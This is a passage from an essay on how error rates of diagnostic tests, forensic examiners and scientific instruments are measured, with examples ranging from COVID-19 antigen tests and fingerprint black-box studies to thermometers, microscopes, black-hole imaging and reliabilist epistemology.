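Lowering the cut-off finds more infections but also produces more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for every possible cut-off. It plots the sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate (1 minus the specificity) on the horizontal axis. The three cut-offs in the table are three points on the curve. A useless test would give a diagonal line, because any cut-off would flag the same share of infected and uninfected people. The curve for a good test rises steeply towards the top left corner.

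The area under the curve summarises how well the test separates the two groups across all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen infected patient has a darker line than a randomly chosen uninfected one (counting ties as half), so it is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. Two tests with the same area can still differ a lot at the cut-off used in practice.

The curve alone is not enough to choose a cut-off, because the choice also depends on the harm of each kind of mistake and on how many of the patients are infected. Moving the cut-off from 40 to 20 would find 15 more infections but produce 52 more false positives, or about 3.5 for each extra infection. That is worth doing only if missing an infection is more than about 3.5 times as bad as giving someone unnecessary antibiotics. A cut-off that suits one clinic may therefore not suit another.

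Investigators should also fix the cut-off before they measure the error rate, or measure the rate on new patients. If they try many cut-offs and keep the one that does best, they have partly fitted it to chance features of their sample. Harald Boas's threshold for the Wassermann test is an extreme case, because it lay above the reaction of every non-syphilitic serum he had examined. Only new sera could show how often it gave false positives.

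### From an error rate to a single result

The likelihood ratio measures how much a test result should change a doctor's estimate of whether a patient has the condition. It is the share of people with the condition who get that result divided by the share of people without the condition who get it. At a cut-off of 40, the ratio for a positive swab is 80% divided by 2%, or 40. For a negative swab it is 20% divided by 98%, or about 0.2.

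The doctor multiplies the odds of infection before the test by the ratio to get the odds after a positive result. In the study, one patient in five was infected, so the odds before the test were 1 to 4. Multiplying by 40 gives 40 to 4, or 10 to 1, so about 91% of positive swabs should be correct. That agrees with the first table, where 80 of the 88 positives were correct. If only one patient in 50 is infected, the odds start at 1 to 49 and end at 40 to 49, so a positive swab is correct about 45% of the time.

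*Performance of self-performed SARS-CoV-2 rapid antigen test* pooled 45 studies of rapid COVID-19 tests in 50,897 people with suspected infections. The sensitivity was 77% and the specificity, rounded to two decimal places, was 1.00. A positive result is still not certain. Its likelihood ratio was about 118 (interval 74 to 188), which corresponds to six or seven false positives for every 1,000 uninfected people. The likelihood ratio for a negative result was 0.21, so a negative test lowers a 50% chance of infection only to about 17%.

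### When a tool has made no errors

The simple formula for a confidence interval fails when investigators see no errors. The observed error rate, p, is then 0, so the interval has zero width and wrongly implies that the tool is perfect, even after only ten trials. In 1983 the statistician James Hanley published a better rule, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended to surgeons. If there are no errors in n trials, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3/n.

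This "rule of three" follows from the chance of n clean trials in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true error rate is p. The rule's upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because any higher error rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

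A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can therefore rule out a death rate above 1%, but not one of 0.5%. In the first trials of the Wassermann test, none of 14 extracts from people without syphilis reacted. That sounds impressive, yet it was compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 19%. (With so few trials the shortcut is a little off and gives 21%.)

The rarer the error, the more trials are needed under this rule. Showing that a tool goes wrong less than once in a million uses takes about three million trials without an error. If one error occurs, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and showing the same thing takes about 4.7 million trials.

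The textbook *Statistics for Business* notes that the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of error. Three million pregnancy strips from one production run do not meet this condition for judging strips in general, because a bad batch of antibody would affect all the strips made from it. A manufacturer that happened to test a good batch could see three million correct results and learn almost nothing about how often its batches are bad.

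### How a study can make a test look too good

A test usually finds some cases more easily than others. Suppose the throat swab detects 96% of heavy infections but only 32% of light ones. Of the 100 infected patients in the study, 75 had heavy infections, of which the swab found 72, and 25 had light ones, of which it found 8. That is 80 out of 100, the 80% in the table. If the investigators had recruited only patients ill enough to be in hospital, all with heavy infections, they would have reported 96%. If the school nurse then tested pupils who felt well, and three-quarters of the infected ones had light infections, she would find only 48% of those infected.

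Researchers call this spectrum bias, because the study and the intended use cover different parts of the range of disease. It can also inflate specificity. If the uninfected people in a study are all healthy volunteers, the investigators will not see the false positives that other throat infections might cause.

Verification bias arises when the test result affects who gets the reference standard. Suppose that, to save money, the investigators order a culture for every patient with a positive swab but only a tenth of those with negative swabs. They still find all 80 true positives and all 8 false positives, but they find only about 2 of the 20 infected patients the swab missed and confirm only about 39 of the 392 true negatives. The sensitivity appears to be 80 out of 82, or 98%, when it is really 80%. The specificity appears to be 39 out of 47, or 83%, when it is really 98%.

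If the investigators picked that tenth at random, they can correct the bias by multiplying the verified negatives by ten. In ordinary practice, though, doctors order further tests for the patients who worry them, so nobody knows the right multiplier.

### Rapid tests for COVID-19

During the pandemic, people used the same antigen tests on coughing patients, contacts of infected people and whole schools of pupils who felt fine. *Rapid, point-of-care antigen tests for diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Dinnes, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), a Cochrane review, pools results from 152 studies of single tests, nearly all of which used one PCR result to decide who was infected. Average sensitivity was 73.0% in people with symptoms (interval 69.3% to 76.4%; 11,662 infections) and 54.7% in people without symptoms (interval 47.7% to 61.6%; 2,641 infections), and the two intervals do not overlap.

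Sensitivity fell from 80.9% in the first week of symptoms to 53.8% in the second. Among people without symptoms, it was higher, at 64.3%, in those with suspected exposure to the virus. Specificity hardly changed, at 99.1% with symptoms and 99.7% without.

Suppose a school or employer tests 10,000 people who feel well, of whom 50 are infected. At the average error rates in the review, the test finds 27 of the 50 and misses 23. It also gives about 30 false positives, so slightly more than half of the positive results are wrong. A later version of the review found that sensitivity was particularly low in screening, and recommended validating each brand of test rather than relying on the average.

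These comparisons pool different brands in different places, so some of the gap might come from the brands. *Diagnostic performance of rapid antigen testing for SARS-CoV-2* rules that out because it reports results for 888 people who took the same two tests, made by Abbott and Roche, at one German diagnostic centre. The tests' sensitivities were 76% and 77% in people with symptoms, but 29% and 31% in people without. Sensitivity also varied with why people came. It was 84% and 85% in people referred by their own doctor, and 49% for both tests in people who came because of a warning on a phone app.

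The amount of virus explains much of this. PCR copies the virus's genetic material in repeated cycles, and the Ct value is the number of cycles needed to detect it, so a low value means a lot of virus. At Ct values up to 25, the two tests detected 95% and 96% of infections. Between 25 and 30 they detected only 19%, and from 30 upwards they detected 2% and 6%.

Symptoms, then, are partly a proxy for the amount of virus, and not always a good one. *High Sensitivity and NPV for BinaxNOW Rapid Antigen Test in Children* reports results for another brand at a mass testing site, where children with and without symptoms had similar Ct values and the sensitivity was about 92% in both groups. The BinaxNOW test also detected every infection with a Ct value of 30 or below, a range in which the Abbott and Roche tests missed many. Because the brands differ and laboratories' Ct values are not directly comparable,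 even the sensitivity for a given Ct value may not hold from one study to another.

### Fingerprint examiners as black boxes

The same method works when the black box is a person. In a black-box study, forensic scientists give examiners problems with known answers and count the mistakes, without asking how the examiners reached their conclusions. *Explosive detection canines in the field* applies this design to sniffer dogs and their handlers.

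Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print, the often smudged and partial mark left at a crime scene, with a clean print from a known person. They rely on trained judgement rather than a numerical rule. Courts had accepted their conclusions for about a century before anyone measured their error rate on a large scale. In 2004 investigators matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to the wrong person, and a review committee at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) then recommended a proper test of how often examiners make mistakes.

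In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested 169 examiners. Each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, of which 520 came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, the researchers searched a database of 58 million people for prints that resembled the latent ones. Examiners could identify (same finger), exclude (different fingers), answer "inconclusive", or reject the latent print as having no value for comparison.

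The most recent comparable study is *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025). It used a larger and newer FBI database, which can find even closer lookalikes, and gave each examiner 80 pairs of prints from different fingers and 20 pairs from the same finger. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) gives the totals for each kind of pair.

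| | Ulery and colleagues | Hicklin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 169 | 156 |
| Pairs in the pool | 744 | 300 |
| Comparisons of different-finger pairs | 4,083 | 11,394 |
| False positives (wrong identifications) | 6 (0.1%) | 23 (0.2%) |
| Comparisons of same-finger pairs | about 6,000 | 2,830 |
| False negatives (wrong exclusions) | 450 (7.5%) | about 119 (4.2%) |

The columns are not quite comparable, because the 2011 rates leave out latent prints that examiners rejected as unsuitable and the 2025 rates include them. Without these prints, the 2025 figures would be about 0.24% and 5%. In both studies, examiners made false exclusions far more often than false identifications. Ulery and colleagues note that examiners work in a culture that treats a false identification as the worse mistake, which is likely one reason for the difference. Examiners also seem to have been poor judges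 of their own record. In 2011, 85% made at least one false exclusion during the test, while 65% said they knew of none they had made since training.

Six false positives in 4,083 comparisons give only a rough estimate of the error rate. The 95% interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.3% if every comparison were independent, but comparisons by the same examiner are not. *Episode 282* (2025), a podcast discussion of the 2025 study's results, reports that one participant made 13 of the 23 false positives. Without that person, the rate would fall from 0.2% to about 0.09%. A defendant therefore can't learn from an average over 156 people how error-prone the examiner in his own case is.

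The examiners in both studies also knew they were being tested. Ulery and colleagues acknowledge that it would have been better to slip test prints into ordinary casework, but this would be hard to do unnoticed in the many laboratories that handle physical evidence. Most of their participants were volunteers. Examiners may be more careful in a test than at work, or less careful because a mistake in a test won't send anyone to prison.

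Even a sound study's false-positive rate is easy to misread. The 0.1% is the share of different-finger comparisons that examiners wrongly declared a match, but the US National Institute of Justice explains it as meaning that examiners were wrong once in every 1,000 times they declared a match. The share of declared matches that are wrong also depends on how many of the compared pairs come from the same finger, just as the share of positive medical tests that are wrong depends on how common the disease is. At the 2025 rates, an office that compared 10,000 pairs, only 100 of them from the same finger, would declare about 63 correct matches and 20 false ones, so nearly a quarter of its declared matches would be wrong.

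### How to count inconclusive answers

An examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would never make an error, but would be useless. *How to make better forensic decisions* describes "inconclusive" as the region between two cut-offs. Examiners identify when the resemblance is above the upper cut-off, exclude when it is below the lower one, and decline to decide in between. They can lower their error rate by moving the cut-offs apart, without getting any better at comparing prints.

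This matters in American courts because the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision lists the error rate among the factors judges should consider when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) recalculates the 2011 figures under different rules for inconclusive answers. Ulery and colleagues counted these answers in the total but not as errors, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Leaving them out gives 0.2%, and counting them all as errors gives 21%. The corresponding false-negative rates are 7.5%, 14% and 55%.

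Critics say the usual practice treats inconclusive answers as if they were correct. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, wanted them left out of the error-rate calculation in a study of handwriting examiners, which would have raised its false-positive rate from 3.1% to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had counted inconclusive answers as neither errors nor correct, since such answers do not raise the rate of correct conclusions either. They had also reported Kukucka's preferred rate, along with several others.

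*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) summarises Dror and Scurich's argument that an examiner makes a mistake by answering "inconclusive" when a print contains enough information for a conclusion. Dror and Scurich say a panel of experts or the majority of examiners could decide which prints do. Swofford and colleagues object that agreement among examiners does not establish the truth. An inconclusive answer makes no claim about whose finger left the print, so it cannot be true or false, though it can break the laboratory's rules for when to decide. They recommend publishing how often each answer occurs for each kind of pair, and giving up the search for one correct error rate.

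These figures come from the 2025 study, except for those in the last column, which gives the likelihood ratio of each answer. The ratio is the first percentage divided by the second.

| Answer | Same finger | Different fingers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% | about 310 |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% | 1.4 |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% | 0.9 |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% | 0.06 |

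An inconclusive answer in this study was very weak evidence that the prints did match. Such answers can be stronger evidence, for or against a match. Luby and Kadane count "inconclusive" and "unsuitable" answers together, and find that in the 2011 study these were 2.2 times as common for same-finger pairs as for different-finger pairs. In a study of bullets, they were a third as common for bullets from the same gun as for bullets from different guns. A jury that heard "inconclusive" about a bullet should therefore have leaned slightly towards a different gun, but could not have learned this from any single error rate.

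The full table is the best answer for anyone weighing an examiner's report, but it doesn't fully resolve Dror and Scurich's worry, because it can't show whether examiners were avoiding prints that their colleagues could judge. Luby and Kadane address this by comparing how much the rate of inconclusive answers varies between examiners with how much it varies between items. The prints are probably the cause if everyone hesitates over the same few, and the examiners probably are if some hesitate over everything. By this measure, examiners accounted for about 16% of the inconclusive answers on different-finger pairs in 2011. For bullets from different guns, the figure was 74% among examiners who sometimes excluded a match on the fine markings.

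### Carrying the rate over to new cases

A method can have a low overall error rate but a very high one on the cases that matter most. Koehler and Liu (2021), in *Fingerprint error rate on close non‐matches*, analysed a compulsory proficiency test taken by 125 fingerprint agencies, which included two pairs of very similar prints from different people. False identifications made up 17 of 107 answers (15.9%) on one pair and 27 of 96 (28.1%) on the other. Two pairs are far too few to give a general error rate for lookalike prints, but they are enough to show that a court should not apply the 0.1% rate to a suspect whom the police found by searching a huge database for the most similar print, at least if the search turned up a print as similar as these.

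The error rate also changes when the same people follow a different procedure. Ulery and colleagues estimated that two examiners working independently would both wrongly exclude the same matching pair 0.85% of the time, about a ninth of the 7.5% rate for one examiner. If their mistakes were unrelated, the rate would be lower, about 0.6% (7.5% of 7.5%), but some pairs mislead many examiners. No two examiners made the same false identification in either study, so a second, blind opinion should catch most of those errors too.

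An error rate therefore depends on the population and the procedure as well as the tool. The 0.1% for fingerprint examination comes from mostly volunteer examiners who each worked alone on a particular set of prints and knew they were being tested, with inconclusive answers counted in the total. The 73% for antigen tests comes from people with symptoms whose infections were confirmed by PCR. Anyone who changes the population or the procedure needs a new measurement, or a good reason to think that the change makes no difference.

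## Checking an instrument when no trusted standard exists

Investigators in an accuracy study must already have a reason to trust their reference standard. If they trust it because it agreed with an earlier standard, they need a reason to trust that one too. Eventually they reach an instrument that they cannot compare with anything better. They need the right answers to find out how often it is wrong, and only instruments of the same kind can supply them.

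The first users of a new instrument could often check some of its results with their own senses. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, notes that seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how their lenses magnified, and that the optics of the time could not explain it. Galileo still kept improving his telescopes. *Science and instruments* (2001) adds that he used optics to interpret what he saw, although the telescope was not a product of science. Anyone could test a telescope by pointing it at a distant building and then walking over to look. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before chemists had the concept of pH, and they could have compared the results with the sour taste of vinegar.

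Duede, who doubts that this reasoning carries over to AI, thinks such reliance was justified because a steady physical process connected each instrument to what it measured. But people could check only part of what they wanted to know. Nobody could travel to Jupiter to confirm the moons Galileo reported, so Galileo had to assume that lenses worked the same way on the sky as on buildings.

### Thermometers

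The senses are even less help with temperature. A hand can tell hot water from cold, but not whether a bath is exactly halfway between freezing and boiling. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, tells how physicists dealt with this in a 2004 book, which NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes with the same title, summarises. Chang calls the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement, and it has four steps:

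1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. The inference requires a law that gives the value of X for each value of Y.
4. To test that law we would need to know both X and Y, but we have no other way to find X.

Thermometers filled with different liquids disagree in the middle of the scale, even if makers mark 0 on each in freezing water and 100 in boiling water and divide the space between evenly. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26.

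In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he took to give a temperature exactly halfway between the two. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, the mixture should have read 40. Mercury came closest at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. However, De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it rises. Using different theories of heat, John Dalton argued that such mixtures must be hotter than De Luc supposed, and René-Just Haüy argued that they must be cooler. Neither could test De Luc's assumption without a thermometer that everybody already trusted.

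In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He reasoned that an object has only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type must at least agree, a requirement he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures, because glass also expands when heated and different kinds expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers passed when Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities and they stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

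Regnault's air thermometers contained a mercury thermometer, which measured the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang doesn't think this spoils the test. There was so little air in the tubes that an error there would hardly have mattered, and Regnault was checking whether the final readings agreed, however he arrived at them.

Comparability can show that a type of thermometer is bad, but not that it is right. Clocks that are all ten minutes fast would still agree with each other. Regnault also found that a thermometer filled with a different gas read about 3 degrees lower than the air thermometer near 320°C. If thermometers filled with that gas had agreed among themselves just as well, he could not have used comparability to choose between the two gases. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, there was no final proof that air was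 right, because there was always another condition to vary. At some point physicists had to judge that the agreement was good enough to work with.

Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, and accepted early thermometers because these mostly matched it. Later they trusted thermometers over the feeling, for example when the same water felt warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one. This process is circular, because nobody can say what temperature is without measuring it, or what counts as measuring it without saying what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that Chang and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen do not regard the circle as vicious, because people can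 improve both answers together.

Iteration is persuasive only if later steps can overturn earlier ones. Physicists eventually wanted to measure temperatures too high for the usual thermometers. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to the NYU notes, Chang thinks these other methods were all as poorly established as Wedgwood's. Their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

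### Microscopes and coincidence

Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence than agreement between copies of one method. Hacking's *Microscopes* (1983) illustrates this with blood platelets, which contain small dots called dense bodies when viewed under an electron microscope. The dots could have been part of the platelet or an artefact produced by the microscope. Researchers put slices of platelet on a metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. They then stained the slices and photographed the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which collects light that the stain gives off. The dots were in the same places. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but the photographs convinced him that he was wrong.

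The two microscopes use almost entirely unrelated physical processes. Hacking says it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same false pattern. By a rough calculation, if the second photograph contained only spurious dots, placed at random and covering 5% of its area, ten dots from the first would all coincide with them about once in ten trillion tries.

People could draw this conclusion without knowing what dense bodies were, and they can also use a microscope without a correct theory of how it works. Ernst Abbe first explained in 1873 how the ordinary microscope forms an image, but people had rightly believed much of what they saw through earlier ones. Hacking also mentions the field emission microscope, which scientists used to make pictures of large molecules. They first thought the pictures were, in effect, shadows, and they kept trusting the same pictures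 after deciding that they came from diffraction, the bending of waves around obstacles.

Similar microscopes can share an error, though. Into the 1860s, microscopists debated whether the globules they saw in living material were real. They were artefacts, and a second observer with a similar lens would probably have seen them too. The argument from coincidence therefore requires knowing something about how the instruments work, if only that one uses electrons and the other uses light from a stain. It also guards only against errors that the two methods do not share. Skaer's microscopes examined the same slices, so if cutting the platelets had damaged them, both microscopes could have shown the damage.

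### Black-box and white-box calibration

In *Calibration* (2017), Tal describes calibration as establishing a reliable relation between an instrument's final states, such as the position of a pointer, and the objects it measures. In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (2013), he notes that people can do this with models of the instrument ranging from a simple "black-box" model to a detailed analytical one.

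In black-box calibration, investigators treat the instrument as a single unit. They use it to measure objects whose values they already know, then draw a curve that converts its readings into values. Tal's example uses metal blocks of known length. Venner (2022), in *Notes on A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement*, objects that this does not explain how anyone makes a block of known length, which is the original problem again. An ordinary diagnostic accuracy study resembles black-box calibration, with the reference standard in place of the blocks.

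In white-box calibration, the user divides the instrument into parts, or modules, and works out what each contributes. For a mercury thermometer, these might be the expansion of the mercury, the expansion of the glass and the width of the tube. This helps when conditions change. A black-box curve for a thermometer made of ordinary glass would give wrong temperatures for one made of crystal, and the user would have to repeat the whole calibration. With a white-box model, the user could measure how crystal expands and replace only that part of the calculation.

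A white-box model of a thermometer needs its own support, because it relies on measurements of how mercury and glass expand, which were probably made with a thermometer. Tal answers that accuracy comes from coherence, meaning that models of different instruments and conditions must give consistent results for the same object. This is a stricter test than checking that two instruments' readings rise and fall together, since that would also happen if both had the same fault.

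### Estimating error rates from two imperfect tests

Medical researchers sometimes have two tests for a disease and no trustworthy reference standard for either. In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that researchers can still estimate both tests' error rates by giving both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of the disease. This is a form of latent-class analysis, so called because nobody directly observes which class, infected or uninfected, each person belongs to.

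The six unknowns are the prevalence in each of the two populations and the sensitivity and specificity of each of the two tests. Every person falls into one of four groups, according to their results on tests A and B. Since the four groups must add up to the whole population, each population gives three independent numbers, so the two together give six.

| | Clinic patients | General population |
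|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 365 | 81 |
| Only A positive | 135 | 99 |
| Only B positive | 85 | 89 |
| Both negative | 415 | 731 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The calculation assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations, and that the two tests' errors are independent given whether a person is infected. If a person is uninfected, a false positive on A does not change the chance of a false positive on B, and if a person is infected, the same is true of false negatives. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two prevalences, d = p₁ − p₂, and J a test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. J is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

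1. Test A is positive for 50% of clinic patients and 18% of the general population. Only the difference in prevalence can explain the gap, so d × J(A) = 0.32. For test B the shares are 45% and 17%, so d × J(B) = 0.28.
2. If the results of A and B were unrelated, both would be positive for 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of clinic patients. The real figure is 36.5%, an excess of 0.14. The excess arises because both tests respond to infection, and it equals p₁(1 − p₁) × J(A) × J(B). The excess in the general population is 0.0504.
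3. Dividing each excess by 0.32 × 0.28 cancels both Js. This leaves p₁(1 − p₁)/d² = 1.5625 and p₂(1 − p₂)/d² = 0.5625, which hold if p₁ is 50% and p₂ is 10%.
4. Then d is 0.4, J(A) is 0.8 and J(B) is 0.7. In the general population, true infections account for 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 percentage points more positives on test A than its false-positive rate alone would give. Subtracting 8 from 18 leaves a false-positive rate of 10%, so A has a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity of 90%. The same steps give B a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity of 80%.

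The equations have a second solution, in which the infected and uninfected groups are switched and both tests are worse than guessing. Investigators have to rule this out by assuming that the tests are better than guessing.

Independence is much harder to justify. Suppose all the true values stay the same, but something in some uninfected people's blood sets off both tests. Each test still gives 10% of uninfected people a false positive, but 5% now get one on both tests, up from 1%. The number of people positive on both tests rises to 385 in the clinic and 117 in the general population. Repeating the calculation with the new figures gives these estimates.

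| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in the clinic | 50% | 53% |
| Prevalence in the general population | 10% | 16% |
| Sensitivity of A | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity of A | 90% | 96% |
| Sensitivity of B | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity of B | 90% | 95% |

The calculation treats many of the shared false positives as infections, so both tests look better than they are and the disease looks more common than it is. The investigators could not detect this from the results, because the wrong estimates reproduce all the new figures exactly. A third population with the same shared errors would not help, since the wrong error rates would fit its results too. Adding terms for shared errors, one for infected and one for uninfected people, leaves eight unknowns to estimate from only six numbers.

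The Wassermann and Kahn tests for syphilis detected the same antibodies, so investigators could easily have mistaken agreement between them for independent confirmation. To avoid this mistake, investigators need to know roughly what each test responds to. Even two tests with different mechanisms can fail together, for example if a nurse takes a poor swab or the patient carries very little virus.

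### Confirming a gauge with its own readings

Jonathan Vogel, in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), imagines a driver called Roxanne who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and then that the gauge was right. After doing this many times with different readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge, because she would have reached the same conclusion about a broken one.

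Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs. If the gauge is in fact reliable, each of Roxanne's steps seems justified under reliabilism. Stewart Cohen generalized the problem in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), arguing that it threatens any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know the source is reliable.

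Roxanne's check is worthless because it could not have counted against the gauge. Regnault's check was not bootstrapping, because it could have counted against air thermometers and did count against mercury ones, though it tested only consistency. Epistemic iteration avoids bootstrapping as long as the new instrument can correct the old one. Black-box calibration also avoids it if the known values come from somewhere other than the instrument.

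Hacking's comparison of two microscopes also escapes this objection, since the dots could have been missing from the second photograph. His discussion of metal grids comes closer to Roxanne's reasoning. The makers draw a large lettered grid and shrink it photographically, and he says we know this process is reliable because we can check the result with a microscope. Checking with only one microscope would be almost circular, but a dozen kinds, using unrelated processes, show the same letters.

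Hui and Walter's estimates depend on how often the tests disagree, so the data can show that a test is poor. But the data cannot show that the tests' errors are independent. Investigators need evidence for that from outside the two sets of results, and if they assumed independence merely because the model fitted, they would be reasoning much as Roxanne does.

### Pictures of black holes

Astronomers face an extreme form of this problem when they make images of black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a worldwide network of radio telescopes. Its first image, published in 2019, shows the black hole in the galaxy M87. The telescopes sample so little of the incoming signal that many very different images would fit the data. Software has to fill the gaps using assumptions, such as that the image is smooth, and nobody can go closer to check the result.

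The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) team made images with several programs and many settings, as Doboszewski and Elder describe. A ring appeared consistently, so the team trusted it. The bright spots on the ring moved when the method or settings changed, so the team treated them as artefacts. This resembles Hacking's argument but is weaker, because all the programs used the same observations, and a fault in that data could have affected every image.

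Machine learning played no part in those official images, but astronomers want to use it because they collect data faster than they can analyse them. Doboszewski and Elder set four conditions for trusting an opaque program. Its developers should train it on a wide enough range of possibilities, keep track of the biases their choices introduce, and test it where other methods have already established the results. If they use it beyond those cases, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

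A search for asteroids in old Hubble telescope images shows what such testing can look like. Over 11,000 volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used these to train a neural network. It found 2,487 further candidates, of which the researchers confirmed 1,701, or 68%. They did not need to know how the network picked them out. (The 68% is a positive predictive value, and does not show how many trails the network missed.)

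PRIMO, a machine-learning method for black hole images, is harder to check. It used the same 2017 data to produce a picture of the M87 black hole twice as sharp as the original. Its developers trained it on 30,720 snapshots from simulations of hot gas around black holes, and it fills gaps in the data with patterns from those snapshots. They set the black hole's mass in the simulations partly from the EHT's earlier estimate, so PRIMO's picture is not fully independent of the earlier ones. If the pictures agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

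Some evidence suggests that PRIMO does not simply reproduce its training data. When researchers trained it on random blobs instead of simulated black holes, it could still reconstruct black hole images accurately, though less efficiently. The simulations are a bigger worry for Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The EHT team compared simulations of it with eleven observed properties, and no simulation matched them all. The team cannot tell whether the physics, the numerical methods or one of the measurements is at fault.

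Doboszewski and Elder accept that opaque programs can help monitor black holes at the resolution astronomers have already reached. They would not rely on PRIMO's finer details, because no independent method can yet check whether those details are real.

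## Whether a good record justifies believing the next result

Premise 2 of the argument for opaque AI is that it is reasonable to act on a diagnostic test because of its measured error rate. A user normally has to believe a result, at least to some degree, before acting on it. The premise therefore relies on the claim that a low error rate can justify believing a result even if the user has no idea how the test produced it.

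In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman defended a general theory of this kind, the reliabilism that Vogel attacks with his fuel-gauge story. Goldman noticed that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking and guesswork, tend to produce errors, while good ones, such as seeing something clearly at close range, mostly produce truths. He concluded that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that produced it. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works, or even that it is reliable. A small child who sees a dog is justified in believing that a dog is there, even though the child doesn't know how eyes work.

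Philosophers call such theories externalist because they allow a belief to be justified by something the believer is unaware of. Internalists think a justified believer must have a reason they could, in principle, give.

### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour (1980), in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge*, imagined Norman, a man who is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the US president is in New York. The belief is true, and his clairvoyance produced it. Goldman's theory seems to imply that the belief is justified, but BonJour thinks Norman is irrational to hold it, because as far as Norman can tell, he would be right only by luck.

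Keith Lehrer (1990) gives a similar example in *Theory of Knowledge*. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature accurately and gives him correct beliefs about it. He correctly believes that it is 104 degrees, but he has never wondered why such thoughts occur to him or checked whether they are right. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature.

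Goldman answered in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) that Norman does have a reason for doubt. If Norman were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed himself forming inexplicable beliefs that later turned out to be true. He remembers no such beliefs, so he should distrust this one.

This answer suggests how Norman and Truetemp could come to have justified beliefs. Suppose Truetemp keeps a diary for a year. Each morning he writes down the temperature that occurs to him and then looks at a thermometer, and the two nearly always agree. If the thermometer then breaks, he has an excellent reason to believe his next thought about the temperature. He still knows nothing about the device in his head, so he needed a record of results rather than an explanation of how the device works.

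Someone who knows a test's published error rate is much like Truetemp with his diary, except that other people kept the record. The objection doesn't apply to her if she has reason to trust those people. A customer who has never seen the error rate may have a weaker reason to trust the test, such as knowing that pharmacies rarely sell tests that nobody has checked. A person who finds an unlabelled device in a drawer and believes whatever it displays is like Norman, however accurate the device is.

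Reliabilists and internalists can disagree when a record is misleading. A doctor in the 1930s who had read the Wassermann test's results from syphilis clinics had a reason to believe a positive result in an apparently healthy bride, but many positives among such brides were false. An internalist could call the doctor's belief justified but mistaken, while a reliabilist who counts only results from people like the bride would call it unjustified. Premise 2 is safest if it requires both that the error rate is low and that somebody has measured it well enough to give the user a reason to believe it is low.

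### Which error rate applies to a result

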